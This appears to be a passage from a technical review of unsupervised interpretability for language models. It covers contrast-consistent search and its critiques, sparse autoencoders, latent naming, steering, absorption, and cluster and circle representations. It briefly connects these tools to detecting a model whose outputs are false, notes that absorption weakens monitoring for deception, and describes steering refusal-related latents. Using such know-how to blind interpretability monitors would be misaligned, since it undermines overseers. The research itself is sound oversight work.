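Guessing would score about 50%, so CCS did well above chance without labels, but much worse than the labelled probe. Its accuracy also varied widely between models. CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% on T5 but lowered it from 64.3% to 62.1% on RoBERTa. On GPT-J, which generates text one token at a time as today's chatbots do, it reached only 61.7%.

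Burns and colleagues mainly wanted a method that would still work when a model's output is false. To test this, they put a list of absurd answers in front of the questions, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. The list had little effect on most models' accuracy, but it lowered UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a list of correct answers had much the same effect on the model, so the absurd list may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual text. CCS also kept its accuracy only on activations from the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that reads the input. On the decoder, which produces the output, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

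Directions trained on one dataset often worked on others. Training on Amazon reviews alone gave an average accuracy of 71.8% on the other tasks, which would be hard to explain if CCS had learned only a quirk of the reviews.

### What the pairs contribute

The consistency loss was supposed to single out truth. To check how much it mattered, Burns and colleagues also tried a method without it. They subtracted one normalised vector in each pair from the other and ran PCA on the differences, keeping only the first direction. This method scored 70.1%, almost the same as CCS.

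Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, give a calculation that helps to explain the similarity. Let a and b be the projections of x⁺ and x⁻ onto some direction. After normalisation both average zero, so

Var(a − b) = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab]

The first two terms are large when the projections are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when a and b have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA on the differences therefore favors directions with roughly the same properties that CCS looks for, without using probabilities.

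Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the CCS loss in turn, using the language model Llama-2-7b and five datasets on which CCS worked well. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% across the datasets with only the confidence term, and from 60% to 70% with only the consistency term. They found that the confidence term moves θ towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and truth is often one of these directions in pairs built to differ in truth.

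So most of the useful information comes from the pairs. The person writing them has to know what kind of difference to create and, in some designs, which statement is true. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) also finds a direction from paired differences, but each pair contains a correct and an incorrect completion, so the writer has to know the fact. Swapping the two completions in any pair leaves the line through activation space unchanged. The paper therefore describes the direction as label-free up to one sign bit, but treats the construction of the dataset as supervised.

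Burns and colleagues' pairs avoid this, but their setup uses labels in a less obvious way. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that they balanced the datasets so that both answers were equally common. Someone with unlabelled questions can't check this balance. It matters because if every correct answer were "Yes", every x⁺ would be true, and subtracting the average would remove truth together with the word "Yes".

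### Arbitrary properties also satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few other features of a language model would be as consistent as truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss gives no reason to expect this. Any property h that is either 1 or 0 for each question, such as whether the question contains the letter k, defines a read-out with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is always 0. This read-out therefore has the lowest possible loss, and the method's answer to every question is h.

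A second theorem covers read-outs that are less than certain. It uses a corrected confidence term that treats probabilities near 1 the same as those near 0. With this term, the pair (0.9, 0.2) has a loss of 0.02, and so does (0.1, 0.8), which gives the opposite answer. Reversing a trained read-out's answers to any set of questions therefore leaves the loss unchanged.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that the theorems show only that such read-outs exist. A linear function of the activations may not be able to express them, and training may not find them. Which one CCS finds depends on the model, the prompt and the optimiser, so experiments were needed to test whether the proof matters in practice.

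They used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Each review appeared in a pair of texts, followed by a claim that its sentiment was positive (x⁺) in one and negative (x⁻) in the other. They added "Banana" to the end of both texts in half the pairs and "Shed" in the other half. On the original texts, CCS, PCA and k-means all identified the sentiment well. With the extra words, their accuracy fell to 50%. PCA and k-means separated Banana from Shed instead, as did many of the CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting points.

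This is puzzling at first, because both texts in a pair end with the same word. A direction for "Banana" alone would give them equal values and fail the consistency test. Laurito and colleagues' explanation is that a model can have a separate direction for a combination of two properties, here the label and the added word. A simplified example shows how such a direction would look to CCS:

| Review | Added word | Truth direction (x⁺, x⁻) | Combination direction (x⁺, x⁻) |
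|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| Positive | Shed | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Negative | Banana | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Negative | Shed | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |

Along both directions, the two texts in each pair have opposite values, and the values for x⁺ average zero, as do those for x⁻. Normalisation therefore changes nothing. With a large enough θ, either direction can bring the loss as close to zero as desired. If the model represents the combination more strongly than truth, PCA will return the combination's direction.

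Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction than ending texts with "Banana". They described Alice as an expert, then inserted a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive" at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. A probe trained with labels still predicted the sentiment, so the activations still contained the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the unsupervised methods might have detected only whether the two sentiment words in the text matched, rather than a representation of Alice's belief.

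The effect varied between models and tasks. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, it appeared only when Alice's view was repeated several times. In another experiment, the prompt didn't state Alice's opinion about the final example but implied it through earlier examples, in which she gave wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs matched her implied answers about companies, while PCA and k-means stayed accurate. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the CCS errors on three other models, where CCS stayed accurate. The evidence is therefore much stronger for explicit distractions than for implied ones.

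### Attempts to single out truth

Burns's companion post suggested that a model might have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few. They argue that predicting internet text requires representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and that each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not count these features. Stricter rules of logic would not answer it, because a simulated expert's beliefs might obey those rules too.

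Laurito and colleagues dealt with the simpler distractions by changing the normalisation. They averaged the two vectors in each pair, which cancels whatever differs between them, including truth. They then clustered the averages, so that pairs ending in the same word tended to fall into the same cluster, and normalised each cluster separately. In the table above, if all the Banana pairs form one cluster, the combination direction averages +1 for x⁺ and −1 for x⁻, and subtracting these averages removes it. Truth still averages zero within the cluster, so the subtraction doesn't remove it. On the language model Mistral-7B with random words added, average accuracy rose from 53% to 77% for CCS and from 51% to 81% for PCA, compared with 94% for a labelled probe. Laurito and colleagues say their method doesn't separate what a model knows from what it simulates someone else knowing.

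Another approach is to add constraints. In 2024 Belrose and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI added a constraint to the PCA version so that it favours directions that give the same answer when the question is paraphrased. This should help rule out directions that depend on accidents of wording, but it would not rule out one that tracks Alice's opinion, because paraphrasing the question leaves her opinion unchanged.

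Changing the prompt can also help. Farquhar and colleagues tested Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy improved when the text began with an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths. They regard this as a further problem, because the instruction shouldn't matter if the method were detecting knowledge, and without labels there is no principled way to tell which prompt is best.

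Schouten and Bloem look at several candidate directions. They keep only the last term of the variance formula and search for directions along which a and b are most strongly opposed. This search has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on a random start. It produces a ranked list of perpendicular directions, each with a score. If the first score is much higher than the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single difference. The method was about as accurate as CCS where CCS was reliable.

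On COPA, a set of questions about plausible causes and effects, the first two directions both stood out. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the strongest values on the first and found that it tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, with "His guests went hungry" at one end and "His guests were gracious" near the other. The second direction identified the correct answer 70% of the time. The scores had indicated that the pairs contained more than one contrast, but working out which direction was which required someone to read examples and measure accuracy with labels.

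In the same study, Schouten and Bloem applied PCA to the activations at the full stop of statements about which country a city is in. The first direction classified 51% of the statements correctly, and the second 97%. On two other datasets, the first direction scored 56% and 53%, while a later one scored above 90%. Without labels, an analyst would have had no obvious reason to prefer the more accurate direction.

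One response is to treat CCS as a general tool for finding whatever distinguishes the two statements in each pair. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal apply a version of it to harmful and safe statements and examine whether the model's representations stay consistent when a statement's polarity is reversed.

### Truth directions on harder data

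*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these problems occur in more realistic settings. It compared CCS and PCA on Llama 3.1 models with several alternatives, including prompting methods and probes trained on labels for an easier task. One test used school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. This fits the idea that the methods follow whatever is most prominent to the model.

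One test used public statements from a fact-checking website, with no artificial distraction added. Each statement had separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, nearly every method's answers still matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. The only exceptions were methods that combined many PCA directions, and these weren't reliable across the other tests. The prompting methods failed in the same way, so the problem wasn't specific to reading activations.

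The effect of imbalance was less predictable. CCS and PCA did at least as well with only incorrect mathematical solutions in the training set as with a balanced set, which surprised Canavan and colleagues, but they did significantly worse with only correct ones. When the task was to recognise malicious sequences of computer commands after training almost entirely on safe ones, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen safe sequence ranks above a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, an unrelated task, scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

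Labels don't guarantee a general truth direction either. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10 they ranked the negated versions almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A researcher who has labelled examples of negated statements can detect such a failure and choose another layer.

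Recent evidence also weakens the hope that activations contain much knowledge missing from a model's answers. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) investigates this without training a classifier and concludes "Mostly Not". Where activations and answers do differ, an unsupervised method would be most useful on questions that nobody can answer, but Canavan and colleagues warn that its failures there could go unnoticed because there would be no correct answers to compare with.

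## Sparse autoencoders on language models

Contrast-consistent search finds one direction at a time and requires someone to write contrasting pairs of texts first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead takes activation vectors from ordinary text and finds thousands or millions of directions. Its main assumption is that each vector is a weighted sum of only a few of these directions, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

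### Encoder, code and decoder

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer they study. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of numbers z, called the code:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a table of weights with one row for each entry of the code, b_enc is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the vector from the code:

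x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. Each entry of the code and its corresponding direction make up a latent, which is active on an input when the entry is above zero. There are usually many more latents than units in the layer.

Training looks for the weights and offsets that minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

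The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the code's entries, and λ sets its weight. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without the second term, an SAE could reproduce its training data without separating it into meaningful parts.

Halving every entry of the code and doubling the length of every direction would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

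Training adjusts only the SAE's weights, so the search for directions uses raw activations alone. Researchers still choose the layer, the text, the number of latents and the sparsity coefficient λ.

### Three directions in a plane

An invented example shows what the penalty contributes. Suppose a layer has two units but stores three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Only one is active at a time, all three are equally common, and their strengths vary in the same way. The activation vectors then form a three-pointed star centred on zero. PCA looks for the axis along which they vary most, but the variance along an axis at angle θ is proportional to

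cos²θ + cos²(θ − 120°) + cos²(θ + 120°) = 1.5

The angle drops out, so PCA has no preferred axis.

Now take the point (0.8, 0), and assume that the SAE already has the right directions. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so many codes rebuild the point exactly:

| Code | Rebuilt point | Active latents | Sum of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| (1.0, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.8, 0) | 3 | 1.4 |
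| (1.8, 1.0, 1.0) | (0.8, 0) | 3 | 3.8 |

Any code of the form (0.8 + t, t, t) works if t isn't negative, and all of these codes have the same reconstruction error. Their entries add up to 0.8 + 3t, so the penalty is smallest at t = 0, where only the first latent is active.

The penalty also helps training find the directions. A dictionary rotated by 60 degrees could still rebuild (0.8, 0) exactly, but it would need two latents at 0.8 each, which would double the sum to 1.6.

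In this case a simple encoder can compute the best code in one step. The point's projections onto the three directions are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The same encoder is less accurate when several features are active together. With the first two features at strength 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each feature is measured at half its strength. An exact search for the sparsest code would avoid this error, but is computationally intractable in general. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) preferred the simple encoder both for this reason and because a more powerful method might recover features that the language model itself can't extract from its activations.

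### Other ways to enforce sparsity

Penalising the sum of the entries makes all of them too small. With λ = 0.2, the exact code for (0.8, 0) has a loss of 0 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Lowering the active entry to 0.7 adds an error of 0.01 but cuts the penalty to 0.14, for a total of 0.15. Training therefore pushes the SAE towards the slightly wrong reconstruction (0.7, 0).

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) with a variant called TopK. The encoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, and the autoencoder is trained on reconstruction error alone. With k = 1, the example gives exactly 0.8. For the same number of active latents, TopK rebuilt activations more accurately than the original design.

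The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, however simple or complicated it is. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two common alternatives. BatchTopK sets a total number of latents for a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets any value below it to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.3 becomes 0, while 0.9 stays at 0.9.

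The amount of sparsity can matter as much as the method. The survey cites an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. Nobody knows the right value of k for a real language model.

### Naming latents with another language model

Nobody can read the top-scoring texts for millions of latents, so researchers use a language model to name the latents. OpenAI researchers introduced this approach in 2023 for single neurons.

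Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open version of this process in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They recorded each latent's activity over 10 million tokens of text, then used the language model Llama 3.1 70B to describe each latent from 40 short passages with the active tokens marked. One latent's passages included the phrases "will return to", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The resulting description was about prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often indicating a return or reversal.

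To test the description, a second language model reads it, without seeing the recorded strengths, and predicts the latent's activity on other passages. Paulo and colleagues added detection and fuzzing to the older simulation test:

| Test | What the language model predicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly the latent is active at each token | Correlation with the real strengths, from −1 to 1 |
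| Detection | Which passages activate the latent at all | How well the predictions separate the passages |
| Fuzzing | Which passages have the correct tokens marked | How well the predictions separate correct from incorrect markings |

Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama would cost about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. They also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the texts. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

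A description can score well and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" gets a high simulation score because few of the other texts in the test contain the word. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore regard near misses (here, other uses of "stop") as stronger evidence than random text.

The choice of examples also affects a feature's name. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages with the strongest activity, the descriptions were concise but often didn't fit passages with weaker activity. Top images caused the same problem for image classifiers. Passages from the whole range of activity sometimes led to descriptions that were too vague. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that pipeline choices account for most of the variation in scores.

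Naming a latent therefore relies on the texts and on another model's knowledge of language, such as what "retreat" and "circle back" have in common. The scores measure only how predictable a latent is. In some settings, SAEs trained on random networks score about as well.

### The founding studies

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They worked mainly on the residual stream, a running total that each transformer layer reads from and adds to. It has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M. Training each SAE used 5 to 50 million activation vectors and took under an hour on one graphics processor.

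GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, and GPT-3.5 predicted each latent's activity on ten other text fragments, five with strong activity and five chosen at random. The first five latents in one dictionary, which nobody selected for their quality, show how uneven the results were:

| Description | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
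| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 SAE latents with 150 directions from each of four other sources: single units, random directions, PCA and independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for directions along which the distribution of projections is as far as possible from a bell curve. In the model's early layers, the SAE's latents had by far the highest average score. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they were barely better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later latents may be harder to describe from the input text because they mainly influence the output.

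Single units were no easier to interpret than random directions. Bau and colleagues had found the opposite in an image classifier, but the residual stream is one of the layers where the choice of units is largely arbitrary. Sparsity also seemed to matter more for the scores than dictionary size. Dictionaries with fewer latents than the layer had dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

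Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons in much more detail. They used 8 billion activation vectors, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and focused on one with 4,096. One of the researchers rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activity. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A rating of 0 meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The sample was small, with 162 latents and neurons in total, but the latents also did better in tests with Anthropic's language model Claude.

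One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where it was most active. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so a search through single neurons would have missed Arabic as a separate concept.

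In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Some latents responded to famous people or cities, and others to abstract properties such as security flaws in code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to pictures of it, although the SAEs had been trained only on text.

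### Steering as a first check of use

Bricken and colleagues point out that the language model's later layers play no part in training the SAE, so they provide an independent check of whether the model uses a latent. When the researchers switched off the Arabic latent during Arabic text, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also fixed the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, and the generated text matched the latent's description.

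Templeton and colleagues did the same with a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set it to ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to many kinds of programming error. Raising it made the model report an error in correct code, and giving it a large negative value made the model predict the output faulty code would have produced without the mistake.

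A clean test has to separate the effect of the edit from the effect of an imperfect reconstruction. If a researcher changes the code from z to z′ and replaces x with the new reconstruction, the output reflects both. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a correction that adds only the difference to the original vector:

x′ = x + W_dec(z′ − z)

In the earlier example, the SAE rebuilt (0.8, 0) as (0.7, 0). Switching off the first latent with this formula leaves (0.1, 0), the part missing from the SAE's reconstruction. Replacing the whole vector with the SAE's edited output would leave (0, 0).

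Even a clean edit doesn't show how the unedited model reaches its answer. Setting a feature to ten times its usual maximum puts the model in a state it never reaches on its own, and the change may affect the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. Steering is still much better evidence that the model uses a feature than a good description of that feature is.

A latent's effect on the model's output can also help with naming it. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in the language model Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words connected with reputation. The texts that activated this latent had no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. Across latents in the same layer, those with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly more interpretable effects on the output. Some latents that seem meaningless from their input texts may therefore have clear names based on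 their effects.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often uses several latents for a concept that a smaller one represents with a single latent. Researchers call this feature splitting. In the smallest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three for base64. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more for base64.

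Splitting can reveal distinctions that nobody thought to look for, and the parts are often easy to recognise. But it means the number of concepts a researcher finds depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Aiming for better reconstruction doesn't determine the right size. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary, with a direction for every possible vector, could rebuild each vector perfectly from a single latent but would reveal no structure.

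Absorption is more troublesome, because a latent with a convincing name fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this with the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. In one SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, a latent activated on most words that start with S but not on "short", which activated a latent for that specific word instead.

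The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, s and t, and that the vector for the word "short" is s + t:

| Dictionary | Latents active on "short" | Sum of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for s and t | Two, each at 1 | 2 |
| One latent for s, another for (s + t)/√2 | The second, at √2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the vector exactly, but the second has a lower penalty. The second dictionary can still represent every other word that starts with S if the encoder keeps the first latent inactive on "short".

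Chanin and colleagues produced the same effect in artificial data with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature did not activate if the more specific one was present.

To confirm that this was happening in Gemma, they trained a probe on labelled examples to detect "starts with S". Switching off the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter. After they removed the component of the latent's direction along the probe's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The activations therefore contained the first-letter information and the model used it, although the "starts with S" latent did not activate.

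Absorption occurred in every SAE in the study, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent, which is a problem for anyone using a latent to monitor a model for deception. Detecting absorption required labels, which a researcher looking for unknown concepts wouldn't have.

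### Dead latents and the unexplained remainder

During training, some latents stop responding to any input. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never activated across 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in their smallest dictionary, 35% in the next and 65% in the largest, which had about 12 million working latents out of 34 million.

Better training solves much of this problem. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without countermeasures, but with them, only 7% died in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. They started each latent with the same direction in the encoder and decoder. They also added a second training objective that used dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones had missed.

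The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct is harder to deal with, and its importance depends on how it is measured. A common measure compares the damage from replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction to the damage from setting them to zero. By this measure, Gao and colleagues' dictionary preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance at predicting text. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. The 98.2% figure overstates the reconstruction's quality because setting the residual stream to zero is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

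Dictionaries can miss rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They estimated that a dictionary would need roughly a billion working latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A combination of broader latents can still represent a concept that lacks its own, as "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City.

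### How researchers build and use SAEs now

Research groups now publish SAEs as ready-made tools. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, covered every layer of its Gemma 2 models, and similar collections exist for Llama, Qwen and newer Gemma models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the two smaller models, the set includes separate SAEs for the residual stream and two other parts of every layer.

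These SAEs use JumpReLU and penalise the number of active latents instead of the sum of their strengths. For the smallest model, the dictionaries have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, far fewer than the largest dictionaries of 2024, and the target is 80 or 160 active latents per token. Raising the target had little effect on explained variance but generally improved the language model's predictions when it ran on the reconstructions. This is another sign that explained variance can miss what a model depends on.

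Other designs try to reduce splitting and absorption by building a hierarchy into the dictionary. Some nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, so that broad concepts can keep their own latents alongside narrower ones. The original loss is also still used, for example in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses SAEs to detect AI-written text. In multilingual search, researchers have used SAEs to remove information about a text's language so that the system can match texts by meaning.

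To test steering, He and colleagues looked for latents that make Qwen3 refuse requests. They ran a harmful request and a refusal through the model, then picked candidates by how often and how strongly each latent was active on the words of the refusal. Strengthening selected latents pushed the model towards refusing. The researchers counted any reply containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" as a refusal, so they could have counted some replies that apologised and then answered. The SAEs learned their directions without labels, but the researchers needed an example of a refusal to find the relevant ones.

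## Concepts that form groups or curves instead of single directions

SAEs look for concepts that correspond to single directions, but some concepts fit this poorly. A word either names an ice hockey team or it doesn't, which is more like belonging to a group, and the days of the week form a cycle. Researchers have therefore also searched activations for groups of nearby vectors and for curves.

### Clusters of words in BERT

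Most early studies of the language model BERT used probes to look for categories from linguistics, such as parts of speech. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) grouped the activation vectors first, then asked people what the groups meant.

They took 250,000 sentences from news articles and kept about 210,000 words in context, leaving out function words and words that occurred only once or more than ten times. Their algorithm, hierarchical clustering, starts with every vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the squared distances within clusters. They stopped at 1,000 clusters, a number they found by trial because the standard methods for choosing it were unreliable. Unlike k-means, hierarchical clustering also produces a tree that records which clusters would merge next. It needs about 400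 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors, which is why the sample was small.

Three annotators then judged 279 randomly chosen clusters from BERT's final layer, with access to the original sentences. They found 243 (87.1%) meaningful. They also considered 187 clusters together with a sibling in the tree, and 142 of these formed a meaningful larger group, such as American and British rock bands. The annotators' final set had 174 different labels, 152 of them about meaning.

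Dalvi and colleagues compared the clusters with existing linguistic labels, counting a match when at least 90% of a cluster's words carried the same label. Parts of speech matched 30% of the 1,000 clusters and capitalisation patterns 23%, while no other set of labels matched more than 10%. The clusters were often more specific than the labels. Two sibling clusters both contained decimal numbers, which share a single standard tag, but one held percentages and the other sums of money. Other clusters separated land, sea and flying animals, or baseball players from footballers. One cluster combined words for female relatives with "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny". It even included "housekeeping" from a sentence praising welfare staff for uncovering an error in benefits.

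The annotators were free to invent labels and could give one cluster several, so 87.1% is a generous measure. It also shows only that the clusters make sense to people, and BERT may not use them. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) applies the same procedure to text classifiers to get closer to the model's decisions. It clusters the vector that represents the whole sentence together with the word vectors.

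### From clusters to regions

In 2022, Black, Sharkey and colleagues set out a theoretical reason to look for groups instead of single directions. Each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off, and as long as none switches, the later layers apply one fixed linear calculation to the activation vector. The activation space therefore divides into many small regions, each with its own calculation. Doubling the length of a vector can move it into another region, so a direction may mean one thing at low strength and another at high strength. When Black and colleagues clustered raw activations from an image classifier and from GPT-2, most clusters had a single meaning, such as DNA strings or a particular emotional state. But most of the directions they found in the same networks with non-negative matrix factorisation also had a single meaning, so the experiment gave little reason to abandon directions.

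Plain clustering loses the differences within each group. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, keep them by describing each vector as

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where μₖ is the centre of region k, the columns of Wₖ are directions that apply only inside that region, and z lists how far x extends along each. Suppose a region has its centre at (3, 4) and one local direction, (0.8, −0.6). The vector (4.6, 2.8) is then the centre plus 2 times the local direction. In one region of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, moving activations towards the centre made the model favour words for genres, such as "thriller" and "sitcom". The local directions separated fantasy, television and detective stories.

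Shafran and colleagues started from k-means and then, without using labels, adjusted each region's centre and local directions to make 100 million activation vectors as probable as possible. Each region had ten local directions, but rotating the ten together fits the data equally well, so the method identifies the space they span and not the individual directions. The models were divided into up to 32,000 regions. Regions in the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, tended to cover one word in different contexts, while those in Llama mostly covered broad themes. Larger concepts often extended over several regions. For example, a region for happiness was next to one for surprise. Of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

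The researchers also compared their regions with publicly available SAEs. Weighted by size, 96% of each reconstruction consisted of parts that made sense in context, against 29% for the SAEs. I would not rely on that comparison, because the researchers tested the two methods differently. An SAE latent passed if its ready-made description fit the text, whereas for the local part of a region, annotators judged whether a vector's nearest neighbours shared a concept.

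The tests on the model's output are more convincing. In one benchmark, researchers edit selected components to change the continent, country or language that the model associates with an entity. Regions scored between 60% and 86% and SAEs between 56% and 72%, although both needed labels to select the components. The region centres alone did about as well, but on a multiple-choice task, using only the centres cut Gemma's score from 80% to 39%, so some information lies in the differences within a region. For steering, the centres' median score was roughly twice that of the SAEs on Gemma and usually higher on Llama, but asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either.

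### Weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle. Seven separate clusters could also represent the days, but a list of clusters wouldn't record that Tuesday comes just before Wednesday.

To see what a single direction would miss, place the seven days evenly on a circle of radius 1. Neighbours are 360 ÷ 7 = 51.4 degrees apart, and a day's projection onto Wednesday's direction is the cosine of the angle between them:

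| Day | Angle from Wednesday | Projection onto Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 0° | 1 |
| Tuesday, Thursday | 51.4° | 0.62 |
| Monday, Friday | 102.9° | −0.22 |
| Sunday, Saturday | 154.3° | −0.90 |

A reading of 0.62 on the first direction could mean Tuesday, Thursday or a weakly represented Wednesday. A second direction, at right angles to the first, distinguishes them, with readings of −0.78 for Tuesday, 0.78 for Thursday and 0 for Wednesday at any strength. In the plane of these two directions, moving two days forward from any day is a turn of 102.9 degrees.

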